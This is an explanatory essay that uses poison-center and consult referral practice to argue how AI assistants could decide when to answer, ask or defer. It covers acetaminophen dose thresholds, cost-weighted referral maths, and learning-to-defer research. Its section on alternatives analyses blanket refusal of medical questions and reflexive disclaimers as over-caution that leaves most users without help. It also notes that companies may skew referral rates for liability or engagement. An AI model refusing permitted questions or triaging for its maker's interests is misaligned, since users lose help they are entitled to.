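# Specialist referral in medicine as a model for when AI assistants should defer

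## How poison centers and consult services pass cases on

In medicine, the people who take questions first answer most of them and pass on the rest. A family doctor treats a sore throat but refers a heart murmur. A poison center nurse handles a call about a toddler who swallowed soap but pages a toxicologist about a more unusual case. Doctors call this referral, or escalation when it is urgent. The general term is deferral, which means passing a decision to someone else instead of making it. The people who take a question first are the first tier, and the people they pass it to are the second tier. AI assistants are now the first tier for many medical questions, so it matters which ones they pass on and to whom.

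Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a 32-year-old pregnant woman who took her husband's antidepressant by mistake and asked an AI platform what to do. The platform offered no diagnosis or treatment and told her to call the national Poison Help line. Within minutes she was talking to the New Jersey Poison Control Center, where specialists considered the drug, the stage of her pregnancy and other details before deciding what she should do next. The article, which comes from the university that houses the center, doesn't name the platform or report what advice she got or how she fared.

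Diane Calello, the center's medical director, credits the platform with having "recognized it couldn't provide the personalized assessment the situation required." That may be true, but a single case can't show it, because a platform that sends every question about a swallowed drug to the hotline would have given the same reply. The hotline clearly worked, since somebody answered who could provide the assessment that the platform had not.

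### One call through a poison center

The Poison Help line routes each call to one of 53 regional centers, normally by the caller's area code. The person who answers is usually a specialist in poison information, who is a nurse, a pharmacist or occasionally a physician. Centers train their own specialists, who need three months to a year before they can answer calls alone, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Forging a Poison Prevention and Control System* (2004). Some centers also employ poison information providers, who come from other health occupations and have less training. They take low-acuity calls and requests for information under the direct supervision of a certified specialist, according to StatPearls' *Poison Control In The United States* (2023).

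The specialist finds out who has been exposed to what and looks the product up in Poisindex, a commercial database that lists ingredients, toxicity and suggested treatment. The specialist then judges how severe the poisoning is likely to be and makes a recommendation. *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments* (Metz, Marsolais and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that the centers' own association paid for, reports that the first phone call about a human exposure took 10.8 minutes on average at seven centers. Most callers then stay where they are, with instructions for care at home and sometimes a follow-up call.

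The specialist can consult a medical toxicologist, a physician who has added a two-year fellowship in poisoning to an earlier specialty. The Oregon Poison Center (2024) has a toxicologist on call by pager at all hours, a written guideline on when a specialist should make contact, and a separate procedure for what to do before paging. In California, the specialist's legal duties include "determining the necessity for additional medical consultation" (California Code of Regulations, title 22, § 100201.03). Centers also keep outside experts on call, such as mycologists for mushrooms and herpetologists for snakes, because no staff could have detailed knowledge of everything that poisons people.

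A caller goes to the hospital when the specialist judges that care at home will not be enough. The center then notifies the hospital and provides the details of the case and the toxicology of the substance. Its staff may keep advising the doctors there.

The latest annual report of the National Poison Data System, to which all the centers report, covers 2024. That year the centers handled 2,418,426 cases, including 2,092,689 human exposures and 285,736 requests for information, according to America's Poison Centers (2026), the association that accredits them. The National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* reports that people managed 66.6 percent of exposures on the spot, without medical intervention. About 83 percent of exposures were nontoxic or minimally toxic, or had a minor effect at most, while 1.8 percent led to major effects or death.

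Many of the remaining third were already in hospital when a doctor or nurse called for advice, so the centers had not sent them there. Health care facilities accounted for 24 percent of all cases in 2024. Some local reports count the two groups separately. The Arizona Poison and Drug Information Center's *Pinal County Annual Report 2024* counts 1,143 cases that stayed on site, 140 in which the patient was already in a health care facility or on the way to one, and 71 that the center itself referred there. Excluding the 140, the center referred about 6 percent of the people it might have kept at home. The Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *Annual Reports* give a similar picture, with callers safely managing 93 percent of exposures in a residential setting at home in 2025. Two local reports don't establish a national rate, but they suggest that poison centers, as a first tier, handle more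 than nine in ten of the cases that reach them from home without referring the patient on.

Families who don't call the poison center first often make emergency visits they probably don't need. Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* describes a review by toxicologists of 348 cases of children under six who came to New Jersey emergency departments after a suspected poisoning, without a prior call to the center or a referral from anyone else. About 65 percent probably could have stayed at home. The researchers made that judgment afterwards, and they work at the university that houses the center, but the gap between these families and those who call is still large. It suggests that a first tier can spare many worried parents an unnecessary emergency visit, as well as catch the serious cases.

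A pediatrician and a pharmacist, Edward Press and Louis Gdalman, set up the first poison center in Chicago in 1953 to advise doctors and nurses by telephone. By 1978 there were 661 centers, and the person answering might be a physician or a clerk. The American Association of Poison Control Centers set voluntary standards that year. Small centers merged into regional ones, and a single national phone number followed in 2001.

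### When a doctor is the one asking

The Chicago center began, in effect, as a consult service. In a consult, one clinician asks another for an opinion on a patient. The specialist may advise formally, after seeing the patient, or informally, in a corridor. The treating doctor usually remains in charge of the patient's care and makes the decision. Hospitals handle much of their specialist work this way. For example, a surgeon whose patient develops an irregular heartbeat after an operation asks a cardiologist what to do, and the patient stays on the surgical ward.

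Poison centers do the same for toxicology, by telephone. Emergency doctors call to ask what the poison might be, which laboratory tests to order, whether the patient needs dialysis, or where to find an antidote. Calls from health care facilities have grown from about 20 percent of calls about human exposures in the early 2000s, according to Institute of Medicine figures, to 24 percent of all cases in 2024. Requests for information have fallen to about a quarter of their 2002 level, and Metz and colleagues tentatively suggest that people now look such things up online.

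When a doctor calls a poison center, a specialist in poison information takes the call first and often passes it to a toxicologist. The same specialist is the first tier when a parent calls and the second tier when an emergency physician calls. A tier is a position in a particular case rather than a rank, and a system can have more than two tiers.

The treating doctor's continuing responsibility is clearest in the paperwork. The Ontario Poison Centre's *Poison Centre Consultation Form* (2026) lists facts the hospital should have ready before calling, including the patient's weight and vital signs, the time of exposure, and the strength and amount of each substance. It also carries a notice that the advice is "NOT an order set" and that the treating clinician must review and verify every recommendation. This makes sense because the adviser on the telephone knows more about the poison, while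 the doctor at the bedside knows more about the patient and can catch advice that does not fit.

There is less evidence that consults improve patient outcomes than one might expect for such an established practice. The Missouri Poison Center cites studies in which a poison center consult was associated with an average hospital stay of 1.9 days, compared with 3.2 days without one. *Medical Toxicology Consultations and Mortality Among Patients With Poisonings in the PICU* covers 52,836 poisoned patients in pediatric intensive care between 2019 and 2023. Only 5.4 percent of them had a toxicology consult. Of these, 0.8 percent died in the unit, compared with 2.0 percent of the others, even though the two groups had similar predicted risks of death.

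The difference is striking, but nobody assigned the consults at random. Patients without a consult were more likely to have injuries as well, and hospitals with a toxicologist on hand may be better in other ways. The French guideline *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* found no study good enough to settle whether calling a poison center improves a patient's care. It still recommends seeking an expert opinion in severe or complex cases, based on the judgment of its expert panel. Support for the medical model that AI would borrow comes more from long practice and good sense than from trials.

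### Two reasons to refer

A poison center specialist pages the toxicologist when a case requires knowledge the specialist lacks. For example, a caller may describe a combination of drugs that the specialist cannot assess, but a physician who has seen more poisonings may be able to. The toxicologist advises by telephone, and the patient may stay at home throughout.

A specialist may know exactly what is wrong and still send a caller to hospital, because the patient needs monitoring, an antidote or dialysis, which nobody can provide over the telephone. The Institute of Medicine recognizes both a lack of resources and a lack of knowledge as reasons for transfers between hospitals, which become necessary when the first hospital lacks the "facilities or expertise" to manage the patient.

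Referrals for lack of knowledge and referrals for lack of means need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because both bring someone else into the case. Training the specialist better or improving the database should reduce referrals for lack of knowledge. Referrals for lack of means need not fall, and could even rise, because a better-informed specialist will spot more people who ought to be in hospital. Similarly, a stronger model may be a good second tier when an AI assistant doesn't know enough, but no model can draw blood or set up a drip through a chat window.

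Referring for lack of knowledge and referring for lack of means also call for different kinds of judgment. For the former, the first tier has to judge whether its answer is likely to be right; for the latter, it has to judge whether the patient needs something the setting can't provide. An assistant might be good at one and bad at the other. It could be excellent at recognizing which of its answers are shaky, but when it correctly recognizes that a user has taken a dangerous dose, keep explaining the pharmacology instead of telling them to get to an emergency department. An experiment that measures one of these skills is therefore weak evidence about the other.

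Both reasons apply in many cases. A drowsy patient who has swallowed an unfamiliar drug needs an ambulance first, and the toxicologist can advise the hospital while the ambulance is on the road.

The account of the pregnant woman in New Jersey doesn't make clear whether she needed the poison center because the chatbot knew too little about her or because it couldn't take on her case and see it through. Calello's remark about personalized assessment suggests the first reason, and Bruce Ruck, the center's managing director, adds that the important facts often come out only in conversation. But a chatbot could have asked how far along she was and how much she had taken. If it could also have judged the answers correctly, she needed the poison center less for its knowledge than for its ability to handle her case. The reason affects how an assistant should be designed, because a better model would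 have had no need to refer her in the first case but should still have referred her in the second, however good it was.

### The proposal for AI assistants

The proposal is to build an AI assistant as a first tier, with a defined scope, explicit referral rules and an actual second tier to refer cases to.

The assistant's scope is the stated range of questions it answers without hedging. The closest human counterpart is probably the poison information provider, who has limited training, handles the simpler calls and works under someone who can take over. The referral rules specify in advance which features of a case, or of the assistant's own uncertainty, should make it pass the question on. They must also specify where the question goes, which depends on the reason for referral. A question that is merely too hard can go to a stronger model or a human expert, while a person who needs hands-on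 care has to reach a place that provides it.

The second tier is the part that designers can most easily provide in name only. It needs a particular person or service whose job is to take the case and who can be reached when the case arises. Oregon's toxicologist, for example, carries a pager. An assistant that tells a user to "consult a healthcare professional" at two in the morning on a Sunday isn't referring them to anyone in particular.

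Jacaranda Health, which works with pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, already runs something close to this. It sent out appointment reminders by text message, and the women wrote back with questions, some about avocados and some about swelling and headaches. At first, nurses answered them one by one. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service now gets 15,000 questions a day, and that an AI program called PROMPTS interprets them, prioritizes them and flags the women who may need care immediately.

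There are two easier alternatives. One is for the assistant to refuse every medical question. This is abstention, which means withholding an answer whether or not anyone else then takes the question. An assistant that says nothing about doses never gets a dose wrong, but people with easy questions, who are the majority, get no help. If poison centers had refused everyone in 2024, they would have given no advice on about 1.4 million exposures that callers managed on the spot. Some of those people would have safely done nothing, and others would have gone to the emergency department, like the New Jersey families who never called.

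A refusal also withholds good answers. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) reports that when Erick Holder, an obstetrician in San Antonio, tested how ChatGPT-5 counsels a pregnant person about acetaminophen, the replies matched professional guidelines better than the researchers had expected. The test covered only one drug and one model, but a blanket refusal would leave everyday questions like this one unanswered.

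A refusal that includes a working phone number is much better than one that doesn't, but it still leaves every case to the second tier. That may be reasonable for poisoning, because a free line with trained staff is available at every hour. Most other subjects have no such line. The platform in the Rutgers case may have been refusing in this way. A simple test is to ask it about a plainly harmless exposure as well as the antidepressant. It is sorting cases only if it answers the first question and refers the second to the hotline.

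The other alternative is to answer everything and attach a disclaimer to each reply. The user at least gets the information, but a warning that appears every time doesn't help them tell whether their own case is serious. Suppose that two of every hundred people with a poisoning question are in serious danger, which is roughly the national proportion. If all hundred are advised to consult a doctor, a person who sees that advice still has a 2% chance of being in danger. If the assistant gives the advice to only ten people, including both serious cases, the chance rises to 20% and the advice is worth acting on. A disclaimer on every reply leaves users to judge how serious their case is, which they asked the assistant about because they couldn't judge it themselves.

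## Setting the threshold for referral

A referral system needs a threshold for how dangerous a case must look before the first tier passes it on. Poison centers try to set this threshold in advance for each drug, so that the specialist on the telephone can apply an existing number instead of choosing one during the call.

### A written threshold for acetaminophen

Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is the painkiller in many children's syrups. A large overdose can destroy the liver, but an antidote, acetylcysteine, usually prevents the damage if treatment starts within eight to ten hours. Most young children who swallow the syrup by accident come to no harm, and the specialist has to pick out the few who need a blood test.

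*Acetaminophen Poisoning* (Dart, Erdman and colleagues, 2006) cites a survey of managers at American poison centers, which found that referral doses ranged from 120 to 201 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Whether a child stayed home or went to an emergency department could therefore depend on which center took the call. The guideline's panel set the threshold at 200 mg/kg for children under six who had swallowed the drug once, by accident. In 2025, a new panel of 21 experts reviewed the threshold for the United States and Canada. It kept the figure and now applies it to everything taken within 24 hours, according to *Out-of-hospital assessment and triage of paracetamol (acetaminophen) exposure* (Fox, Dalton and colleagues).

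Suppose a child who weighs 15 kg drinks syrup containing 160 mg of acetaminophen per 5 ml. If the child drank 60 ml, the dose is 1,920 mg, or 128 mg/kg, and the child can stay at home. If the child drank 100 ml, the dose is 3,200 mg, or 213 mg/kg, and the parents should take the child to the emergency department. The threshold for this child and this syrup is about 94 ml.

Even the child who drank 100 ml needn't rush, because doctors can't interpret the blood test until four hours after the dose. Dart's panel wanted such a child to arrive in time for a test at four hours, so the specialist has to allow for the drive and the likely wait. If nobody knows when the child drank the syrup, the family should leave at once.

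Some children are referred to hospital whatever the dose. Dart's panel recommended this for signs of poisoning such as repeated vomiting, tenderness over the liver or a change in mental state. If there was any suspicion of self-harm, or that somebody gave the drug maliciously, the panel wanted the patient in an emergency department immediately. A young child who has swallowed an unknown amount is also referred. Scottish practice is similar. Right Decisions' *Paracetamol overdose* sends every self-harm case and every patient with symptoms to hospital.

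These overrides apply when the reported dose is a poor guide to what the patient needs. A vomiting child may already be ill, however much the parents think is missing from the bottle. People who have tried to harm themselves may conceal how much they took, and they need help even if the blood test is clear.

The limits are lower for repeated doses. Under the 2025 guideline, 100 mg/kg a day for more than 48 hours is enough for referral. A child who drank 60 ml of syrup this afternoon can therefore stay at home, but a feverish child whose parents have given the same amount every day since Monday should be in hospital by Thursday. This is consistent with the deaths of young children that Dart and colleagues found in the medical literature, nearly all of which followed repeated overdosing.

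The evidence for setting the threshold at exactly 200 mg/kg is limited. Dart and colleagues found no randomized trials. Most of the observational studies supported keeping children at home below 200 mg/kg, and one model of blood levels supported 250 mg/kg. However, a few reports described actual or potential toxicity in young children at 146 to 190 mg/kg. The studies were probably all too small to detect such a rare event.

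The Alex's *Management of paracetamol overdose using SNAP protocol* (2023), from a children's hospital in Brighton, uses a lower threshold, counting anything over 150 mg/kg as a significant ingestion in a child under six. If the 15 kg child had drunk 80 ml, or 171 mg/kg, an American specialist could have advised staying at home, while the Brighton doctors would have treated the dose as significant. Dart and colleagues expected no important national differences in the drug's toxicity, but they warned against using their guideline where conditions outside hospital might differ. A threshold depends on how people weigh the two possible mistakes as well as on what the drug does.

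### What a missed danger costs

Let p be the probability that a caller is in danger. Suppose that missing a danger costs 7 and a needless referral costs 1, which is the ratio that one benchmark of AI triage uses. If the first tier keeps the case, the expected cost is 7p. If it refers the caller, the referral is wasted only when the caller was safe, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Referring is better when

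7p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

Suppose a missed danger is seven times as bad as a needless referral, and a hundred callers each have a 10 percent chance of being in danger. Referring none of them means ten missed dangers, which are as bad as 70 needless referrals. Referring them all means 90 needless referrals, so it is better to refer none. At 15 percent the figures are 105 and 85, so it is better to refer them all. In general, if a missed danger is L times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 1/(1 + L) chance of danger.

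Doctors have long used this sort of reasoning to decide whom to treat. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, added the option of a test, which produces two thresholds. If the disease is unlikely enough, the doctor does nothing. If it is likely enough, the doctor treats without testing. In between, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide. The child who drank 100 ml falls between the thresholds, because the hospital will measure the drug in the blood before deciding whether to give the antidote. For an AI assistant, the easiest test is often to ask another question.

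The formula can also be used backwards, to work out how many times worse than a needless visit a miss must be to justify a given threshold. For acetaminophen, the answer is far more than 7. In 2003 alone, American poison centers received reports of 38,989 children under six who had taken the drug. Their database listed 14 deaths in that age group over the 14 years to 2003, and only one followed a single overdose, in a child who had also swallowed an antihistamine and iron. Nobody knows the exact risk just above 200 mg/kg, but a child who takes that much surely has much less than a one-in-eight chance of dying or losing their liver. If the chance were one in a thousand, for example, referral would make sense only if a miss were at least 999 times as bad as a needless visit.

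That probably seems about right to most parents when the visit means a lost evening and a needle, and a missed case could mean liver failure. A miss is so dangerous because it delays treatment. In one large study that Dart and colleagues cite, 0.4 percent of overdose patients died when treatment began within 12 hours, compared with 19 percent when it began after more than 48. The 7:1 ratio makes the arithmetic easy, but an assistant that used it for every kind of danger would fail to refer far too many of the rare and terrible cases.

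Some needless referrals are also more burdensome than others. A needless call to a poison center takes only a few minutes, while a needless night in an emergency department is much harder on a family, especially when the department is full. An assistant should therefore have a lower threshold for suggesting the call than the hospital.

### When the second tier misses things too

The calculation so far assumes that the second tier catches every danger it receives. Suppose instead that it misses a fraction e of them. Keeping the case still costs 7p. Referring it now costs 1 − p for the needless referrals plus 7ep for the dangers that the second tier overlooks. Referring is better when

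7p > 1 − p + 7ep, which means p > 1/(8 − 7e).

If the second tier misses one dangerous case in five, e is 0.2 and the threshold rises from 12.5 percent to about 15 percent. If it misses half, the threshold is about 22 percent. If it misses them all, the threshold is 100 percent and nobody should be referred.

A worse second tier should mean fewer referrals, even though the callers are in just as much danger, because a referral is only worth the harm it prevents. When the second tier misses one danger in five, referring a person in danger prevents 5.6 units of expected harm instead of 7, while a needless referral is as much trouble as before. Raising the threshold is the best the first tier can do with a poor second tier, but the callers it no longer refers are worse off than they would be with a good one. The sensible response to a high e is therefore to improve the second tier or find another.

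For acetaminophen, e should be low when the child arrives in time, because the hospital has an effective blood test and antidote. An assistant's designers will often know much less about where it sends people. If they assume that a referral always ends well, they will set the threshold too low and count failed referrals as successes.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers reached similar rules by studying when a program should reject a case, or decline to classify it. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the subject to C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

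Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, with d between 0 and 1. The program calculates the probability of each possible answer and picks the most likely one. If that answer has probability m, the chance of an error is 1 − m, and the program should reject the case when this is greater than d. No other rule does better as long as the probabilities are right. With d at 0.1, the program answers when m is at least 0.9. A lower d produces fewer errors and more rejections.

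Chow's rule in this simple form treats all errors alike, which can be dangerous in medicine. Suppose an assistant is 85 percent sure that a child is safe, and d is 0.2. Under Chow's rule it tells the parents so, because the 15 percent chance of error is below d, but under the 7:1 rule it refers the child, because a 15 percent chance of danger is too high.

Chow's rule is also limited because it does not account for who takes the rejected case. The penalty for rejection is d whether the case goes to a leading expert or to no one. Mao therefore describes abstention as a special case of deferral, with a single expert and a constant penalty.

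Learning to defer is a method that considers the expert's accuracy as well as the model's. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, credits David Madras and colleagues with presenting deferral in 2018 as a way to make a human and a model more accurate and fairer together. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag turned this into a training method with a mathematical guarantee. The best rule is for the model to defer when the expert's chance of being right on the case, minus a penalty for asking, is greater than the model's own chance of being right.

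Suppose an assistant is 70 percent sure of its answer about a drug, and a toxicologist would be right on 90 percent of similar questions. The designers would accept one extra error in twenty cases to avoid paging the toxicologist for all twenty, so they set the penalty for paging at 0.05. Paging then scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, which is higher than 0.70, so the assistant should page. If the question is instead about a mushroom, and the toxicologist would be right only 65 percent of the time, the assistant should answer without paging, even though it is still only 70 percent sure.

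Designers therefore need to estimate the expert's performance case by case. A toxicologist who is right 90 percent of the time may be much more accurate on drugs and much less accurate on mushrooms. An assistant relying only on the average would refer a mushroom question to the toxicologist and get a worse answer than its own. Hard cases also tend to be hard for everyone, so the expert may add least where the model's confidence is lowest.

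To learn the rule, a system needs records of past cases that include the right answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, and the system defers when that answer gets the highest score. Training can't easily minimize the number of mistakes, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves that number unchanged, so it minimizes a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their substitute leads to the best rule if there is enough data.

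Getting the records is likely to be harder than doing the mathematics. A toxicologist's past answers come mostly from cases that somebody chose to refer, so they are weak evidence of how the toxicologist would do on cases nobody referred. For many calls that end with advice to stay at home, nobody confirms the right answer.

Learning to defer also fits only referrals for lack of knowledge, since it compares how likely the assistant and the specialist are to be right. An assistant that is 99 percent sure of the diagnosis should still send the child who drank 100 ml of syrup to hospital, because that decision depends on how likely the child is to be in danger.

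### Several experts, and a confidence score that works

A poison center can send a difficult question to more than one expert, and Mao extends the theory to that situation. The system scores each expert by the chance of a right answer minus a penalty for asking, and picks the highest score, counting itself as a candidate. In the mushroom example, a mycologist who would be right 95 percent of the time, with a penalty of 0.15, scores 0.80, so the assistant should pass the question on after all, to the mycologist rather than the toxicologist. The experts can also be larger and more expensive models.

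Mao analyzes two ways of training such a system. It can learn to answer and defer at the same time, or it can start with a finished model and learn only where to send each case. The second approach matters more in practice, since few hospitals will retrain a large language model to add a referral rule. For both, Mao proves bounds on how far the trained system can be from the best rule available to that type of model. Earlier guarantees often held only with unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of models. The penalties used in training can also depend on the case and the true answer, so a designer can penalize a missed poisoning more than an unnecessary page to a specialist. These results are theorems about training methods, and Mao's experiments on abstention use standard sets of small images, so neither shows that the methods work for patients.

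A confidence threshold works only if the confidence score is related to accuracy. Doku proves that raising the threshold never makes the remaining answers less accurate if and only if there is no band of confidence in which the system is more accurate than it is above that band. Doku calls this condition straightforward, but real scores can violate it.

Doku tested the condition on film recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage records. When the system was unsure because it had little data about a case, withholding the low-confidence answers improved accuracy almost steadily. When the world had changed since the data were collected, withholding answers based on the amount of data did no better on film ratings than withholding them at random. Measuring disagreement among several models helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Similarly, an assistant could be very confident about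 a well-known medicine but wrong because the manufacturer changed the formula last month.

A designer could instead train a separate program to spot the exceptional cases, as Doku tried with the film ratings. Given one exceptional case and one ordinary case, the detector ranked them correctly about 71 percent of the time on its training data and about 62 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Poisonings differ from film ratings, but an assistant that relies on having learned what an unusual case looks like will probably have some of the same trouble.

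### Written rules and case-by-case judgment

The 200 mg/kg rule doesn't use a confidence score, so it applies however confident the first tier is. This is especially useful when the first tier is a chatbot that sounds confident even when it is wrong.

Poison centers use such rules extensively. The National Capital Poison Center runs webPOISONCONTROL, an online tool that the public can use instead of calling. *webPOISONCONTROL* (Litovitz, Benson and Smolinske, 2016) describes more than 1,200 sets of rules, each written by toxicologists for a particular ingredient. In roughly its first year, the tool handled 9,256 cases. It told 73 percent of users to stay at home, 2 percent to go to an emergency department and 25 percent to call a poison center. A toxicologist checked every case and found that the tool had always followed its rules. Following rules consistently is easy for software, but human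 specialists sometimes depart from their guidelines, and some centers have no guidelines.

Rules are also easy to inspect. webPOISONCONTROL (2022) gives its staff users the example of a child who swallowed a cold medicine with two active ingredients. The child could have tolerated a bit more of the decongestant, pseudoephedrine, but was referred for reaching the limit of 7.5 mg/kg for the cough suppressant, dextromethorphan. Anyone who disagrees with the referral can see which number caused it and dispute that number, which they couldn't do if the referral came from a specialist's or a language model's hunch. During the pilot, experts complained that some thresholds were too low, and the developers raised them.

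A rule can fail in cases its writers did not foresee. The makers of webPOISONCONTROL deal with this by screening out many users at the start. In the 2016 version, a user had to confirm that the patient was between six months and 79 years old, had no symptoms or serious illness, was neither pregnant nor suicidal, and had swallowed only one product. The pregnant woman in New Jersey would therefore have had to call the poison center, as the AI platform told her to.

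A rule can also give the wrong answer in a case it covers. Dart and colleagues found that the dose people report is a poor guide to the level in the blood. A calculator uses whatever dose is entered, but a specialist who hears a parent hesitate can ask them to read the label out again. Dart's panel therefore wrote that its guideline doesn't replace clinical judgment.

Chary, Reid and Litovitz (2026) compared rules with judgment in *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call*. They took 800 low-risk cases that a poison center had handled by telephone and entered them into two public tools, webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp.

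| Who advised | Stay home | Emergency department | Call the poison center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison center staff | 740 | 60 | 0 |
| webPOISONCONTROL | 499 | 14 | 287 |
| PoisonHelp | 138 | 0 | 662 |

The staff could settle many cases that the rules could not, and had sent home 235 of the 287 that webPOISONCONTROL passed to the center. The rules' main drawback was extra telephone calls. The tool still passed on the right group, because 18 percent of the 287 cases went to an emergency department, compared with three of the 499 that it kept at home. On review, the staff had been too cautious in two of those three, and the third needed only a nonurgent psychiatric evaluation.

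PoisonHelp, by contrast, doesn't collect the amount or the patient's weight, so it can't apply a limit in milligrams per kilogram. It referred 83 percent of cases, including 381 that webPOISONCONTROL had kept at home. The staff had sent at most three of those 381 to hospital. A crude rule like this can be very safe but resolve few cases at the first tier.

The organization that makes webPOISONCONTROL ran the test at one site. Toxicologists typed in the details, and worried parents would make more mistakes doing so. The test also left out 474 of the 1,274 cases screened, including those that involved self-harm, pregnancy or several substances, the kinds of cases where judgment matters most.

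It is probably best to give an AI assistant the overrides and known dose limits as fixed rules that it cannot set aside, and to leave the rest to its judgment. It could then refer a child who didn't meet the rules for referral if something in the conversation seemed wrong, but it could never keep at home a child who did. This would produce some needless referrals, but it would also prevent a confident mistake from leading the model to disregard the limit of 200 mg/kg.

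### Who should set the costs

Data alone cannot determine how many needless hospital visits are worth accepting to avoid one missed poisoning. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues worked out a similar threshold for treatments, the number of people it is worth treating to prevent one bad event, and concluded that it depends on the values clinicians and patients use.

Poison centers leave setting the referral threshold mostly to professional panels. Three toxicology organizations appointed the members of Dart's panel. It included two specialists in poison information because they would have to use the result. Although the toxicologists wrote the draft, families had at least some say, because reviewers from consumer organizations commented on it, along with reviewers from pediatrics, the emergency services and the federal government.

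The same drug can also have different referral thresholds depending on who assesses the case first. In webPOISONCONTROL, the thresholds for poison center staff are often higher than those for the public, according to Litovitz and colleagues. This makes sense if a trained specialist is more likely to get the facts right and to notice when something doesn't fit. An AI assistant should presumably start with the public's thresholds and use the higher ones only after showing that it can do both reliably.

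The company that makes the assistant shouldn't decide alone how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, because other people bear most of the harm from both. A company that fears lawsuits can send everyone to hospital, leaving families and emergency departments with the expense. A company that wants people to keep chatting may be tempted to refer too few. It would be better for a panel of clinicians, poison center staff and patients to set this weighting for each kind of danger, and for the company to publish the resulting thresholds. The National Capital Poison Center's *webPOISONCONTROL* page lists transparency and more uniform triage among its reasons for sharing its rules with other centers.

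Users should also have some say in the threshold. A parent who lives two hours from a hospital may want to leave earlier than the rule requires, and an assistant can agree to that with little risk. It should be much more reluctant to accept a request for a higher threshold, particularly when the person asking isn't the one who swallowed the drug.

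## Missing facts and missing knowledge

A parent calls a poison center because a two-year-old has eaten some pills. The specialist can't yet tell whether the child is in danger because the parent hasn't said which pills or how many. Another parent reads out the full label of a bottle, which lists an ingredient the specialist has never come across. The specialist may be equally unsure about both children, but should ask the first parent for more information because that parent can supply the missing facts. The second parent has nothing more to tell, so the specialist should look the ingredient up or page the toxicologist.

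Paging the toxicologist about the pills would only waste time, because the toxicologist would have to ask the same questions.

*PassiveQA* (2026) turns this choice into a rule for AI models. If a fact is missing but someone can supply it, the model should ask. If nobody can supply it, or if almost everything is missing, the model should abstain. An assistant with a second tier behind it would defer instead of abstaining. For example, a parent who finds an open pill bottle under the bed may never learn how many pills were in it, so repeating the question won't help.

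Sometimes the first tier can find the missing fact itself. The assistant in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) asks users about their preferences but looks up facts such as order numbers and company policies. A poison center has to ask for facts too, because only the parent can read the bottle.

Inside a language model, the two kinds of uncertainty may not be fully separate. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using pairs of questions that differed in one detail. They made a question ambiguous by asking about the film *Casino Royale* without saying which version, and put a question beyond the model's knowledge by replacing a real novel with an invented one. By comparing the model's internal activity on the two questions in each pair, they found a "direction" for each reason to abstain. Pushing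 the activity along one direction made the model abstain more for that reason, but it also affected how often it abstained for the other. If larger models are similar, you can't tell from an assistant's inclination to hold back whether it should ask or defer.

### What a poison specialist asks

A poison specialist asks much the same questions on every call, because the answer to any of them can change the advice.

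| Question | What the answer can change |
|---|---|
| What was the product? | Which ingredients, and therefore which dose limits, apply |
| How much could it have been? | Whether the dose reaches the limit; a young child who took an unknown amount may need to go to hospital |
| How much does the patient weigh? | Whether the same amount is safe, since many limits are per kilogram |
| When was it, and was it only once? | When a blood test will be useful, how long an antidote has left to work, and whether a lower limit for repeated doses applies |
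| How old is the patient? | Which set of rules applies |
| Are there any symptoms? | Whether the patient needs hospital care regardless of the dose |
| Was it an accident? | Whether the patient needs an emergency department at once because of self-harm or malice |

The specialist doesn't always need an exact answer. If the child would have been safe after drinking the whole bottle, it doesn't matter how much syrup ended up on the carpet. Some answers can also make other questions unnecessary. Once a caller says the patient is hard to wake, the specialist should send an ambulance before asking about weight.

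The referral threshold from the previous section gives a way to calculate how much asking a question helps. A missed danger counted as seven needless referrals, so the threshold was 12.5 percent, and keeping a hundred callers who each had a 10 percent chance of danger was as bad as 70 needless referrals.

Now suppose the first tier asks all hundred about symptoms before deciding. Twenty have symptoms, and eight of those are in danger. Eighty have none, and two of those are in danger. The first tier refers the twenty and keeps the eighty. This results in 12 needless referrals and two missed dangers, which together are as bad as 14 more needless referrals. The total falls from 70 to 26, so the question is well worth the few seconds it takes.

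A triage question is useful only if an answer could change the decision. If one answer raised the chance of danger to 12 percent and the other lowered it to 8 percent, but both were below the threshold for referral, the first tier would keep the caller either way. An assistant should therefore ask questions only as long as an answer could move the case across the threshold. This is harder for a chatbot than for a poison center, because the chatbot has no fixed list of questions for most subjects and its users often leave out important facts.

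### Three models given the same patients

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models can choose between asking and deferring. They showed each model 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the evidence about 50 computer-generated patients with known diagnoses, which made 200 situations. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu didn't tell the models how much evidence was missing. A model that asked could pick one question from a list, and then had to diagnose or defer.

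The three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. When they had all the evidence, they still disagreed in 37 of 50. Qwen asked for more evidence in 80 percent of cases when it had a quarter of it, and in 50 percent when it had all of it. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92 percent of cases, whether it had three quarters of the evidence or all of it.

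Qwen's habit of asking for more information isn't necessarily a fault, because it had no information showing that the record was complete, and a doctor can always ask a real patient another question. The data include the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right action, so they can't show which model chose best. The comparison is also rough because GPT ran with its reasoning turned off. Still, the three models can't all be right about when to ask, and a hospital that switched between them would get a very different first tier.

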